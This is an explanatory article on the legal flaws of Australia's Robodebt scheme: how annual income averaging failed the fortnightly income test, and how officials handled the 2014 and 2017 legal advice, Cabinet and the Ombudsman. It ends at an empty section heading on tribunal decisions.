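# Income averaging and the legal basis of Australia's Robodebt scheme

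## Why an annual average could not prove a fortnightly debt

Robodebt is the common name for a programme (the Scheme) through which the Australian government, from 2015 to November 2019, raised debts against current and former social security recipients. Its official names included the Online Compliance Intervention and, from February 2017, Employment Income Confirmation. The Scheme was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. To find them, officials took the income that a person's employers had reported for a tax year, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and treated each share as what the person had earned in that fortnight. This method is known as income averaging, or as "smoothing" or "apportioning" in some official documents. But entitlement to benefits depended on what the person actually earned in each fortnight, which cannot be determined from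 an annual total alone.

The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and law. The Department of Human Services (DHS), now Services Australia, paid the benefits under the name Centrelink and ran the Scheme. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) supplied DHS with PAYG ("pay as you go") data, its record of what employers had paid each person, usually as one total for the year. The later history involves legal advice from the Australian Government Solicitor (AGS), the Commonwealth's own legal practice, and from the Solicitor-General, the Commonwealth's second law officer, whose opinions government treats as authoritative. The Scheme ended shortly after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 against its use of averaging.

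Two public bodies have since examined what happened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, a former Chief Justice of Queensland, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023 with 57 recommendations. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its investigators examined only whether any of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct in particular events of 2015, 2017 and 2018. Neither body is a court, so neither could give a binding ruling on what the social security law means.

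### How the Scheme produced a debt

According to the Royal Commission's overview, available in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), DHS obtained PAYG data and compared them by computer with the income a person had declared while on benefit. If the two did not match, DHS wrote to the person, who had to go online and explain the difference. If the person did not answer, gave an answer that did not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly across the employment period the employer had nominated. Employers only had to specify the financial year, so the period was often the whole year, even for someone who had worked only part of it. If the averaged income for a fortnight exceeded what the person could earn before losing benefit, DHS assumed it had overpaid them and raised a debt. It could recover the money from current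 benefits or a tax refund, or through debt collectors.

Before 2015, DHS used data-matching mismatches to select about 20,000 files a year for manual review, choosing those where overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment information. Under the Scheme, DHS planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly without an officer's involvement. An averaged figure could support a debt even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online version.

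### The fortnightly income test

The rules for Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment benefit, were in section 1068 of the Social Security Act 1991. The income test starts with the person's ordinary income "on a fortnightly basis", according to the June 2017 text in the Legislation Register's *Social Security Act 1991* (2017). The decision-maker subtracts a free area, the amount a person may earn without losing any benefit ($100 a fortnight in that text, before indexation). Benefit then falls by 50 cents for each dollar of the next $150 of income and by 60 cents for each dollar beyond that. Under point 1068-G7A, with listed exceptions, income counts in the fortnight in which the person first earns, derives or receives it. Austudy, a payment for full-time students, had an equivalent rule. Holmes explained that the policy was to support people in periods of real need, so that someone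 who earned little or nothing in a fortnight would have help then.

A simplified example shows what averaging does to such a test. Assume a free area of $150 and a single taper of 50 cents in the dollar. A woman earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights while she is not on benefit. She then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing and correctly declaring nothing. Her benefit should not fall at all, so her true debt is nil. Her PAYG total, though, is $13,000, and averaging turns it into $500 in every fortnight of the year:

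- averaged income above the free area: $500 − $150 = $350
- supposed reduction in benefit: $350 × 0.5 = $175 a fortnight
- supposed debt: $175 × 13 = $2,275

The false debt would have been larger under the real tapers. With the $100 free area and the two bands in the 2017 text, the supposed reduction is $225 a fortnight and the false debt is $2,925.

The error can also go the other way. Two more hypothetical people have the same $13,000 total and the same 13 fortnights on benefit, and both declared nothing while on it. The simplified rates still apply, with a benefit large enough to absorb the reductions.

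| When the person earned the $13,000 | Income in each benefit fortnight | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights off benefit | $0 | $0 | $2,275 |
| $500 in each of the 26 fortnights | $500 | $2,275 | $2,275 |
| $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | $1,000 | $5,525 | $2,275 |

Averaging gives the same result for all three people because it uses only their total annual income, which is the same for each. Their true debts range from nothing to $5,525. An officer who has only the annual figure cannot tell which of the three he is assessing.

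Deanna Amato's circumstances were close to those in the first row. She worked full-time for the first half of the 2011–12 tax year, then stopped to study. She took the Commonwealth to the Federal Court in 2019, and her solicitor gave the court the figures in *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019). DHS had paid her $2,882.20 of Austudy for five fortnights in 2012. In March 2018 it demanded $2,924.28 back, plus a penalty. The debt was larger than the benefit because DHS had also counted a fortnight for which it had paid her nothing. After she sued, DHS obtained records from her employer and bank and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $485.16 overall.

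There was also a smaller mismatch in timing. PAYG data record gross pay by the year the employer paid it, whereas Amato had to report her wages in the fortnight she earned them. Wages earned in late June but paid in July would fall into the following year's PAYG total, so even the annual figure was not quite the sum of the fortnightly figures the law required.

### Who has to prove a debt

Under section 1222A of the Act, an amount is a debt to the Commonwealth "if, and only if" a provision of the law expressly makes it one. According to the veterans' affairs department (DVA), the relevant provision, section 1223(1), makes a payment a debt where the person who obtained it "was not entitled for any reason to obtain that benefit", and the debt arises when the person obtains the payment. Whether someone owes money for a given fortnight therefore depends on whether they were entitled to that fortnight's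 payment, so an officer needs evidence of income in that fortnight to establish the debt.

The Act does not specify who must produce the evidence. Amato's lawyers found the answer in older cases. In *Hangan* (1982), the head of the social security department argued that an overpayment became a debt automatically, without a decision by an official. The Federal Court unanimously rejected this, holding that an official must first determine that the conditions for a debt exist. In *Kalwy* (1992), where the department sought money from a man's bank, the court required the department to show that the payments it relied on had gone to him. In tax law, by contrast, an ATO notice of assessment is conclusive evidence of the amount due unless the taxpayer proves otherwise in a tax appeal. Social security law has no such rule, and a debt notice under section 1229 tells a person about a debt and when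 to pay it but does not prove that the debt exists.

These were one side's submissions. Brumby-Rendell acknowledged that no court had considered sections 1222A and 1223 in detail, and the Commonwealth conceded the case before a judge had to choose between the parties' arguments. But the conclusion does not seem to depend much on the older cases. Even if *Hangan* is irrelevant and the existence of a debt is purely a question of fact, the relevant fact is still the person's entitlement in each fortnight, which the average does not reveal. The alternative reading would change the position of someone like the third person in the table, who would owe a real debt however badly DHS had calculated it.

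DHS also had a way to get the missing evidence. Under section 192 of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department can require anyone to hand over information that may bear on whether a past payment was payable. DHS eventually used this power with Amato's employer and bank. Its power under section 69 to demand a statement from a former recipient is much weaker, because it covers only matters that arose within the previous 13 weeks. The Scheme's letters asked about periods years earlier than that. They included phrases such as "You need to tell us", but DHS did not issue them as notices under any of its statutory powers, and Holmes found no sign that anyone had considered their legal basis. At least when the Scheme began, DHS's website advised people to keep payslips for only six months.

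### The rules that do allow income to be spread

Parliament has written several rules that spread income over more than a fortnight. In 2014, DHS officials misread one of them, point 1068-G8, and relied on it as authority for their plan. G8 applies only if a person receives a number of payments, each for a period longer than a fortnight, at reasonably predictable or regular times and in reasonably predictable amounts. The decision-maker then works out a daily rate and applies it to the days that fall within each benefit fortnight. In the Act's example, Fred receives $600 every 25 days, or $24 a day. If his first 25 days cover five days of one benefit fortnight, all of the next and six days of a third, he counts as receiving $120 in the first fortnight and $336 in the second. He also counts as receiving $336 in the third, for six days from the first payment and eight from the next.

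G8 applies to someone whose pay period is longer than the benefit fortnight. An annual PAYG total is the sum of many payments, each of which may have covered a week or a fortnight, and it does not show whether they were regular. To apply G8, an officer would have to find out how often the employer paid and whether the amounts were steady, and would probably have the real fortnightly figures by then.

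The other rules are no more help to the Scheme:

- Under point 1068-G7B, a lump sum for work counts in 52 weekly shares over the 12 months after the person becomes entitled to it.
- Leave and termination payments for longer than a fortnight spread over the period to which they relate.
- Section 1073A allows certain lump sums that pensioners earn to be spread over as much as a year. In its explanatory memorandum the government disclaimed any intention "to spread casual earnings over a period greater than a fortnight".
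- Section 1073B does average wages, but only within one instalment period of at most 14 days.

Section 1073C then converts the result of section 1073B into a fortnightly or yearly rate. The income test for single parents on Parenting Payment therefore still depends on fortnightly wages, even though it begins with income "on a yearly basis". Wages of $500 in a fortnight become a rate of $13,000 a year for those 14 days, regardless of earnings in the other 25 fortnights.

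Brumby-Rendell argued that Parliament had expressly provided for income to be spread for limited purposes, so there was no general power to spread it. This looks right, and the Commonwealth did not rely on any of sections 1073 to 1073C in its defence.

### The ten per cent penalty

DHS added a 10 per cent "recovery fee" to debts. Section 1228B permits this only if the debt arose at least partly because the person refused or failed to give information about earnings when the law required it, or knowingly or recklessly gave false or misleading information. A real overpayment caused by an honest mistake in a declaration, or by DHS's own error, would not meet either condition.

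DHS instructed its officers to add the penalty when a person had "failed to provide information" during the Scheme's own inquiries, but no provision obliged anyone to answer those letters. Leaving a letter unanswered in 2017 also could not have caused a debt for 2012. In Amato's case the Commonwealth relied on the other ground, pleading that, on the information its officers had, she had knowingly or recklessly misreported her income. That accusation rested on the averaged figure. If the figure could not show what she had earned in a fortnight, it could hardly show what she had known when she declared her income. Holmes said of the Scheme generally that a penalty implied that the recipient had broken the law, and that such a finding called for correspondingly strong evidence.

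### The case for averaging

There is a reasonable case for what DHS did. Commonwealth bodies have a general duty to pursue money owed to them, and people know more about their own past jobs than a department does, so asking them first is sensible. Compliance officers had used averaging before 2015. Recipients had a chance to replace the averaged figure with real ones, and DHS officials maintained that they used the average only as a "last resort". On this view, silence is a kind of evidence, because a person faced with a wrong figure will normally object. The Commonwealth pleaded something similar against Amato, arguing that its officers could infer that she did not dispute the figures and then form the opinion that she owed the debt.

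According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officers before the Scheme averaged income relatively rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement, and alongside other information that gave some assurance of a reliable answer. A recipient who confirms that she earned about the same every fortnight supplies the evidence that an annual total lacks. The Scheme used the same arithmetic without requiring that confirmation.

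The opportunity to correct the figure is a better argument, but it assumes people knew about it. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent made contact. DHS sent its first letter to Amato at an address she had left some three years earlier, and kept posting letters there after its second came back marked "return to sender". She learned of the debt in January 2019, after DHS had taken her tax refund of $1,709.87. Some people responded and confirmed the employer's total, which was correct for the year, but DHS had not warned them that it would average that total over the whole period.

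Averaging was not really a last resort either, because DHS already held the fortnightly declarations each person had made at the time. Its 2017 instructions told officers not to treat those declarations as "suitable information" unless DHS had previously verified them, although averaged PAYG data could qualify. A mismatch is a legitimate reason to doubt a declaration, and people who under-report do not usually volunteer it. But an officer cannot determine which fortnights are wrong, or by how much, from doubt about the declared figures or from a person's silence, even if that person has read the letter. The employer could have supplied both facts, but asking employers takes staff time, and the savings DHS had forecast depended on removing staff from the process.

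Averaging is not unlawful in itself. The Royal Commission regarded it as legitimate where other evidence showed that the result represented the person's actual income, for instance where a recipient could confirm regular earnings throughout the period. This is true of the second person in the table, for whom the average gives exactly the right debt. Holmes found that assuming everyone was in that position was contrary to the Act.

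Very few benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income over the financial year. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed DSS data from 2010–11 to 2018–19 for his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), and summarised the results in Austaxpolicy. The share with stable income was under 3 per cent for youth payments, around 5 per cent for Newstart and Austudy, and between 5 and 10 per cent for parenting payments. Most of the others had large swings in income, with more than 80 per cent having periods in which their income differed from their own average by over $200 a fortnight. Many people were also on benefit for only part of a year. In 2015–16, about 500,000 people came on to Newstart and 325,000 left it.

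Whiteford's figures describe recipients in general, but DHS pursued those whose records did not match, so the figures do not show what proportion of the Scheme's debts were wrong. Steady earners may have been somewhat more or less common among the people who received letters. They would have had to be many times more common for an officer with only an annual total to reasonably assume that a particular person was one of them.

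## 2014 and 2015: the advice against the plan and the Cabinet proposal that left it out

The plan for the Scheme came from the compliance branch of DHS. In November 2014 DHS officials counted about 260,000 people with data mismatches for the latest tax year, but the department had enough staff to review only about 30,000 of them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission used emails and drafts to reconstruct how the plan then reached Cabinet.

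Jason Ryman, a director in the branch, set out the idea in a minute of 23 June 2014, which his manager, Scott Britton, approved. DHS would use PAYG data to determine what people had been entitled to. Ryman wrote that "the legislation itself is not a barrier", citing point 1068-G8, the rule for pay periods longer than a fortnight. He thought the obstacle was departmental policy, which allowed averaging only as a last resort, but he listed getting advice on apportioning income among the next steps.

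In July a DHS lawyer, John Barnett, raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters refer to a possible debt without giving a figure. Ryman commented that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations about putting the plan forward without testing it with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. According to Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Ryman shared Collins's reservations but felt pressed for time.

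DHS staff also tried the method on their own data. Averaging produced an overpayment in 94 per cent of matches from 2010–11 and no debt in the other 6 per cent. In a December summary covering all 866,857 records, averaging increased debts by 13.06 per cent. The 94 per cent figure shows only how often the method generated a debt, not how often people owed one. The 13 per cent figure should have been a warning, since an overall increase of that size can hide much larger errors in individual debts, in both directions.

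DHS officers openly described "income smoothing" in the first draft of the New Policy Proposal (NPP), the document used to put a spending or savings measure to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee. On the NPP's checklist, they answered "yes" to whether anyone had assessed the legal risk and "no" to whether the plan needed legislation. The NACC found no evidence that they had consulted a DHS lawyer about the draft or the checklist.

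### The 2014 advice

DSS officials heard about the plan at meetings in October 2014. One later told the NACC that she had found it laughable, and another that it was bad enough to make him want to swear, but neither told DHS what they thought. On 31 October Mark Jones, an assistant director at DSS, began asking for advice within his department, and he received separate answers on policy and law.

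David Mason, an acting director in the branch responsible for means testing, gave the policy response on 7 November. He called the plan flawed because averaging "does not accord with legislation". He could not see how a DHS officer could validly determine a debt that way, or how anyone could defend the decision in a tribunal or court when DHS had the power to ask employers for the real figures.

Simon Jordan, a lawyer in the DSS Public Law Branch, emailed the 2014 legal advice to Jones on 18 December. Anne Pulford, the principal legal officer who had passed him the request, was second counsel and received a copy. According to Information Age's *Public servants knew robodebt was dodgy*, DSS had wanted to know whether smoothing was legally defensible. Jordan concluded that a debt derived from smoothing income over a year, or over another defined period, "may not be derived consistently with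 the legislative framework". The NACC describes this as formal advice containing only that conclusion. The Royal Commission's overview, available in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), adds that the lawyers had stressed the requirement to consider actual fortnightly income. The advice was complete, unlike the 2018 draft from Clayton Utz, an outside law firm.

Cameron Brown, a former DSS director, told the Royal Commission that the advice was "black and white" and "as definitive as I've ever seen", SBS reported. That description is hard to reconcile with Jordan's "may not". Brown may have had Mason's answer in mind, since he left the relevant post on 23 November, almost four weeks before Jordan wrote. LSJ, a legal journal, also presents Mason's wording as legal advice given in November. Jordan's sentence was more cautious than Mason's, but it still gave DSS no basis for going ahead without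 at least a fuller opinion.

DSS did not pass either document to DHS at the time. Murray Kimber, the DSS branch manager dealing with the plan, had told colleagues in November that DSS would take it "off the table" and inform DHS once the final legal advice arrived. The advice arrived as the department was closing for Christmas, and nobody did so.

### How the word "averaging" disappeared

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later Kathryn Campbell, the Secretary of DHS, briefed him on the department, and he asked for options to protect the integrity of welfare payments. Mark Withnell, the DHS general manager responsible for compliance, drafted the reply, which included Ryman's plan, under the supervision of a deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly. An early draft, dated 15 January and written for Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, described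 an "income smoothing methodology", estimated gross savings of $1.2 billion and said the plan might need new legislation.

On 16 January Jones sent the 2014 advice to Andrew Whitecross, a senior DSS official. That evening Whitecross emailed Serena Wilson, the DSS deputy secretary in charge of social security, to advise against the plan. He said the department's lawyers had confirmed that the method did not accord with the legislation and that the law would not support the resulting debts. This was stronger than what Jordan had said. DSS repeated this view on 20 January in dot points for DHS, adding that neither current policy nor legislation supported the plan. Withnell received them that day, so from then on DHS knew the substance of the objection, even if it had not seen the advice itself.

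Ryman drafted a rebuttal arguing that no legislation stated how to calculate a debt and that DHS already averaged income when it could not get information from an employer. The Act does, however, state how to calculate the entitlement, on which the debt depends. He asked two colleagues whether there was "any exposure", and Collins thought not. DHS's lawyers had advised him on 14 January, but he had not asked them whether averaging was lawful, and their advice did not address it. On 22 January another colleague drafted an email asking the lawyers almost exactly that. Ryman told her to hold it because he thought they were "very safe" on the policy advice they had.

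That afternoon Whitecross told Withnell in a teleconference that averaging could not by itself establish an overpayment in a given fortnight. By Whitecross's account, which nobody contradicted, Withnell did not dispute this. He replied that DHS lacked the staff to collect the missing information, and that it would not achieve the savings if it excluded small discrepancies and people who had been on benefit for only part of the period. At 4:27 pm Withnell sent Golightly a new description of the plan. He had deleted every reference to smoothing, averaging and the need for legislative change.

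DSS officials noticed the missing legislation and asked DHS to put it back. Whitecross had also realised that new rules would have to apply to past years, and thought this "pretty fatal". Golightly asked why DSS could not say only that the plan required legislative amendment, and DSS cut back its comments. Withnell told Golightly that DHS could still carry out the measure under existing arrangements at a higher cost, but she preferred to keep that "up our sleeve" as a contingency. The sentence about legislation returned to the brief, but the explanation of averaging did not.

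### The Executive Minute and the NPP

The finished brief, known as the Executive Minute, went to Morrison on 12 February 2015. He signed it on 20 February, agreeing that DHS should develop the plan as part of a package and continue to work with DSS on policy and legislative changes. The Cabinet proposal of 25 March differed from it on the most important point:

| | Executive Minute, signed 20 February | NPP, approved 25 March |
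|---|---|---|
| Treatment of income | Policy might have to change to allow this use of ATO data | "will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated" |
| Legislation | DSS had advised that change would be needed | None required |
| Planned reviews | 866,857 | 866,857 |
| Gross savings | $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion |

Because the last two rows have the same number of reviews and nearly the same savings, Holmes inferred that the plan had not really changed. She wrote in the overview that it was therefore "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed DHS had given up averaging or no longer needed legislation.

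The change in wording took about a week. Wilson told the NACC that around 25 February Golightly said Morrison wanted the plan to go ahead without legislative amendment. Wilson replied that the way income was calculated could not change without an amendment. Golightly was not among the NACC's witnesses. Payne's notes of a discussion with her on 2 February include a question about what they could do without legislating. On 27 February Withnell and Britton met Kimber and his superior, Paul McBride, at DSS. Withnell presented a "revised proposal" and told them it would not use averaging to calculate debts.

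In its draft NPP, DHS still explained that it would distribute the income figure from the ATO equally over the period of employment. After the meeting, Withnell had Ryman delete that explanation, insert the sentence saying that nothing would change, and record that no legislation was necessary.

Some DSS officials still had concerns. On 4 March David Hertzberg, a DSS lawyer, advised that the package would need at least some legislative amendments, depending on its details. Kimber told Britton the next day that the NPP needed to indicate this. Britton acknowledged the email, but DHS did not change the document. The NACC thought Britton and Ryman might have been confident that they needed no amendment, or might have misinterpreted an AGS assessment that Britton received on 6 March. AGS had considered only whether the Commonwealth had authority to spend the money, and Ryman testified that he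 understood this. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that every NPP state whether a measure needs legislative change to be lawful, as distinct from legislation to authorise the spending.

DSS then did not pursue the objection. On 24 March its officials sent DHS a checklist of possible legislative changes in the package. The checklist did not include the averaging plan, and Ryman took this to mean that DSS no longer thought an amendment was necessary. The Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure the next day without any warning about averaging or the law.

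### Who misled whom

The Royal Commission and the NACC broadly agree about what the NPP left out, but they reached different conclusions about the people responsible. Holmes put her findings against individuals in the sealed chapter, which became public nearly two and a half years after she made her referrals, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. She found that Withnell knew that the plan involved averaging and that DSS had advised that it was not legal. She also found that he had a central part in the wording and did nothing to ensure Cabinet was properly informed. She found that Campbell was knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee.

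Her conclusion about Morrison was less definite. She wrote that the evidence raised the question of whether he knew the NPP was misleading or dishonestly refrained from making an obvious inquiry. In her published report, she found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not making that inquiry, as a minister in the next government recounted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

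In March 2026 the NACC found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the two departments were preparing the submission. Withnell admitted telling Kimber and McBride at the meeting of 27 February that there would be no averaging, and McBride confirmed this. Britton did not remember Withnell saying so and would have been surprised to hear it, because he had always understood averaging to be central to the plan. The NACC accepted that Withnell had given the assurance, and Britton's understanding of the plan is a reason to think the assurance was false.

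At the Royal Commission, Withnell rejected the suggestion that averaging was fundamental to the proposals and described "relentless" departmental pressure, The Canberra Times reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later heard evidence that he had always known the plan involved averaging. It did not refer him for prosecution because key admissions made to it are not admissible in criminal proceedings and because, in its view, reasonable doubt would remain about the extent of his involvement and his state of mind.

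The assurance mattered because the legal objection had come from DSS. Wilson, who was not at the meeting, said that the new wording of the NPP, the entry on its checklist, and an assurance she believed Golightly had given her on 26 February led her to conclude that DHS had accepted the objection and would keep its manual process. Withnell had ordered both the wording and the checklist entry. His assurance does not explain everything, though, because Kimber and Hertzberg raised the need for legislation again after he had given it.

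The NACC found that neither Morrison nor Campbell had engaged in corrupt conduct. To find otherwise, it had to be reasonably satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that they had breached public trust or done something that could adversely affect the honest or impartial performance of official duties. Failing to notice or ask about a contradiction would not clearly meet that test.

Any judgement of Morrison depends largely on what a reader of the Executive Minute would have understood. Holmes found that its language contemplated averaging and that Morrison understood this. The NACC noted that the final drafts did not mention averaging as such, and the Minute also contained a statement that DHS could carry out the work under existing arrangements. The NACC accepted that Cabinet committee members worked from short summaries by the Department of Finance, with "scant regard" to the attached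 proposals, and had to trust their accuracy. This is a stronger defence for the other ministers than for Morrison, who had signed a document recording the need for legislation less than five weeks earlier. It seems fair to criticise him for not asking what had changed, but that does not prove he was dishonest.

Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging to him as DHS's established practice when a person did not respond and there was no other evidence. Holmes rejected this as untrue. Morrison replied that her findings were "based upon a fundamental misunderstanding of how government operates", according to The New Daily's *‘No contrition’* (2023).

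The documents about Campbell are also inconclusive. On 22 January 2015 Golightly sent her a draft that described smoothing and, less than two hours later, another that did not. Campbell replied that the brief was looking "much more 'punchy'". In March she cleared the costings and received the NPP. She told the NACC that she did not recall Golightly telling her that DSS had withdrawn its view on legislation, and the NACC could not determine whether she attended the committee meeting. She could have seen that averaging had been removed from the text while the savings remained, but the emails do not show that she noticed this or meant to hide it.

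### The 2015 pilot

DHS began work on a pilot in April 2015, within weeks of the committee's approval. Staff handled the cases manually, but they followed the planned rule of averaging the employer's total if a person did not respond. An official on the project described this rule in an email to Emma Kate McGuirk, then DHS's director for means testing. McGuirk supported it on 1 May, provided that people could declare their income for each fortnight and that apportionment was "the last resort".

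About 60 per cent of people in the pilots made no contact, so the rule for non-response applied to them and averaging, supposedly a last resort, became the usual method. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 planned reviews would be decided by averaging. Holmes said people had probably not received the letter, did not understand what they had to do, or thought their dealings with Centrelink were long over.

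Because DHS no longer planned to contact the employer when a recipient did not reply, a low response rate did not threaten the savings and may have increased them. Collins's August 2015 draft report on the pilot made clear that the process involved averaging, but the NACC found no sign that DHS had shared it with DSS. In December the government extended the measure to two more tax years, expecting a further $1.3 billion in savings. DHS put the online system into full operation in September 2016 without a proper evaluation of the pilot.

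## 2017 and 2018: legal doubts, the Ombudsman and an advice left in draft

Press criticism of the Scheme became intense around Christmas 2016, about three months after DHS put the online system into full operation. Most complaints were about the letters and the website, but some commentators questioned the law. On 7 January 2017 Peter Martin argued in the Sydney Morning Herald that issuing a debt notice without evidence of a debt would be unlawful. Malcolm Turnbull, the Prime Minister, forwarded the article to Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services. In his reply, Tudge denied that DHS simply spread a person's income evenly across 26 fortnights, although DHS did more or less that for people who did not respond to its letters.

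DHS had no legal advice on averaging as the Scheme used it. Barry Jackson, a specialist in property and procurement, was acting as secretary while Kathryn Campbell was on leave. He told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that officials had defended averaging as something DHS had always done, and that he usually responded to such claims by asking for the authority. He asked Malisa Golightly around 4 January, and again by email on 6 January, whether averaging was in the legislation or only in the guidelines. She replied that it was at least in the policy, and that the lawyers had started on the legislation.

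### The DHS advice that stopped

The task went to Mark Gladman, an acting general counsel who specialised in health, and John Barnett, who had queried the accuracy of the debts in 2014. They had to find the legislative basis for averaging in each payment and say whether DHS should instead use its powers to get detailed information from employers. Gladman thought the arguments Barnett had found were "weak". On 10 January he told Lisa Carmody, the acting chief counsel, that it would be better to ask AGS, and he drafted an email to one of its lawyers. Carmody spoke to the lawyer, who was available, but before instructing him she wanted to know whether the compliance branch wanted advice and what advice DHS already had.

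Gladman was milder in writing. In his draft advice, he referred to "some reasonable arguments" for averaging, possibly stronger for payments with a yearly income test, and suggested that external advice might be prudent. On 13 January Carmody wrote a more confident note that left out the suggestion of external advice. She argued that the law did not preclude averaging because it did not specify how DHS must work out a fortnightly amount. This argument does not help much, since DHS still has to work out the person's income for that fortnight. Carmody noted that she had delivered a hard copy to Susan Kruse, the acting deputy secretary who had commissioned the work. Kruse denied receiving it.

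Another DHS lawyer, Glyn Fiveash, had already given a clear answer on 11 January, when he emailed advice about debts to an unrelated part of the department. Fiveash, who had considerable experience in social security law, explained that DHS had to apply the same income test when recalculating a past payment as when first making it. DHS therefore had to allocate income to the fortnights in which the person had earned it, and could not just divide an annual amount by 26. A senior lawyer had suggested that Fiveash could help Gladman, but Barnett never spoke to Fiveash and did not know about his advice.

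Annette Musolino, the chief counsel, returned from leave on 16 January. Five days later, after a press report about a possible class action, Golightly told her and another deputy secretary, Jonathan Hutson, that she was not sure DHS needed formal external advice yet and did not want to "scare the horses". On 23 January, Musolino nevertheless recommended a legal review of the whole process. Her list of issues included whether DHS could lawfully average without any other income information. It appears that Golightly decided against the review and that Musolino and Hutson did not press her. Musolino testified that she did not yet know whether there was a problem, and that she would not have been brave enough to confront Golightly directly.

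The same morning, Musolino asked her general counsel for any existing advice on debt recovery, and Fiveash sent his within five minutes. Musolino said she did not read the replies as they arrived but had her office print them for Maris Stipnieks, whose branch advised on social security law. Stipnieks did not remember this arrangement.

### The 2017 advice

On Sunday 15 January, officials from both departments held a teleconference to prepare for a meeting with the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal administration. DHS told DSS that it averaged income only as a "last resort", when it had no other information. Serena Wilson, the DSS deputy secretary, said this surprised her because she had believed since 2015 that DHS had accepted her department's objection. She asked Emma Kate McGuirk, by then a DSS official, to get legal advice.

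McGuirk phoned Anne Pulford, who had been second counsel on the 2014 advice. Pulford recalled McGuirk conveying that the department needed a way to justify the practice legally. That afternoon, Pulford told her supervisor that "we can make an argument to support the position discussed". Two days later, McGuirk asked in writing whether DHS could lawfully use averaging as a last resort to determine a debt if it had income information but the recipient had not said when they earned the money. On 19 January, before the advice was written, a DSS briefing note described senior staff as comfortable that the process was lawful.

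Pulford answered yes on 24 January, "on a general basis", without details of the source of the information or the period it covered. In her view, decision-makers had to be guided by the information they could obtain, and by whether it cast enough doubt on a past payment to justify taking action. DSS later summarised the advice more fully, saying that it would be preferable to ask the person first, but that if they did not respond DHS could raise the debt, and would have to correct the amount if it later learned how the person had actually earned the income.

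This does not answer the 2014 advice, because doubt about a past payment does not establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight. "Last resort" was also misleading, because DHS could still have required the employer to provide records. Averaging is harder to defend when nobody has asked for the records than when they no longer exist. McGuirk did not mention the power to require records when asking the question.

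Pulford wrote in late February that DSS had become more comfortable with averaging but that the legal position had not changed. Holmes found that the 2017 advice was incorrect and that pressure on Pulford had influenced it.

### What the departments told the Ombudsman

The Ombudsman gave formal notice of an investigation on 10 January. DHS sent his office several legal advices about the Scheme's procedures, but not Fiveash's email or Gladman's draft. On 19 February Louise Macleod, a senior official in the Ombudsman's office, asked DSS for any legal advice it had received about averaging, "either in the past" or in connection with the Scheme.

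Pulford found the 2014 advice and told policy staff that the request covered it. Robert Hurman, who was preparing the reply, at first disagreed, arguing that Macleod was asking only about averaging as a last resort. He then accepted the lawyers' view and drafted a reply attaching both advices. But on 23 February, after Wilson had cleared the response, DSS sent only the 2017 advice. Pulford understood that someone at deputy secretary level had made that decision.

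The Ombudsman's office soon learned that there was more. DHS had already given it the Executive Minute of February 2015, which recorded DSS's view that the plan needed legislation. On 24 February Macleod asked for the advice behind that statement and any related notes, documents or emails. DSS sent the 2014 and 2017 advices together on 1 March, with an explanation that made three claims:

- DHS had taken DSS's concerns into account and adjusted the process.
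- DSS had then gained a better understanding of how the revised process would comply with the law, and no longer thought legislation was necessary.
- The 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, because the Scheme averaged income only after trying to get information from the person.

The 2014 plan had also included notifying people and giving them a chance to respond. The instructions for the 2014 advice showed this, but DSS did not send them to the Ombudsman's staff. Hurman's first draft had been more candid, saying it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the plan in 2014 or DHS had changed it later. Catherine Halbert, the group manager responsible, told him both that DHS had adjusted the process and that DSS had come to understand it better. Her staff rewrote the draft to match her account. Wilson asked only that they replace "smoothing" with "apportioning".

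In the report, published on 10 April 2017, the Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The system could calculate the right debt if a person entered their real fortnightly earnings, but if they did not respond, "accurate" meant little more than that DHS had averaged their income correctly. The NACC summarises the report as finding that the Scheme operated consistently with legislative requirements. Peter Hanks, a barrister, criticised the report in July 2017 for not questioning whether the process was consistent with social security law, and Musolino later wrote only that the Ombudsman had not concluded that averaging was unlawful.

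Macleod and her legal team had examined the question and concluded, in a draft appendix, that neither the legislation nor the government's Guide to Social Security Law authorised the averaging DHS was using. The Ombudsman's office removed the appendix before publication, for reasons that remain unexplained. DHS had tried hard to influence the report. Hutson wanted to take out "problem areas", particularly on accuracy and fairness, and a colleague saw an opportunity to "effectively co-write" the report. However, their emails were about an outline the office had sent on 30 January, and do not show that DHS had anything to do with removing the appendix.

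### The tribunal decisions

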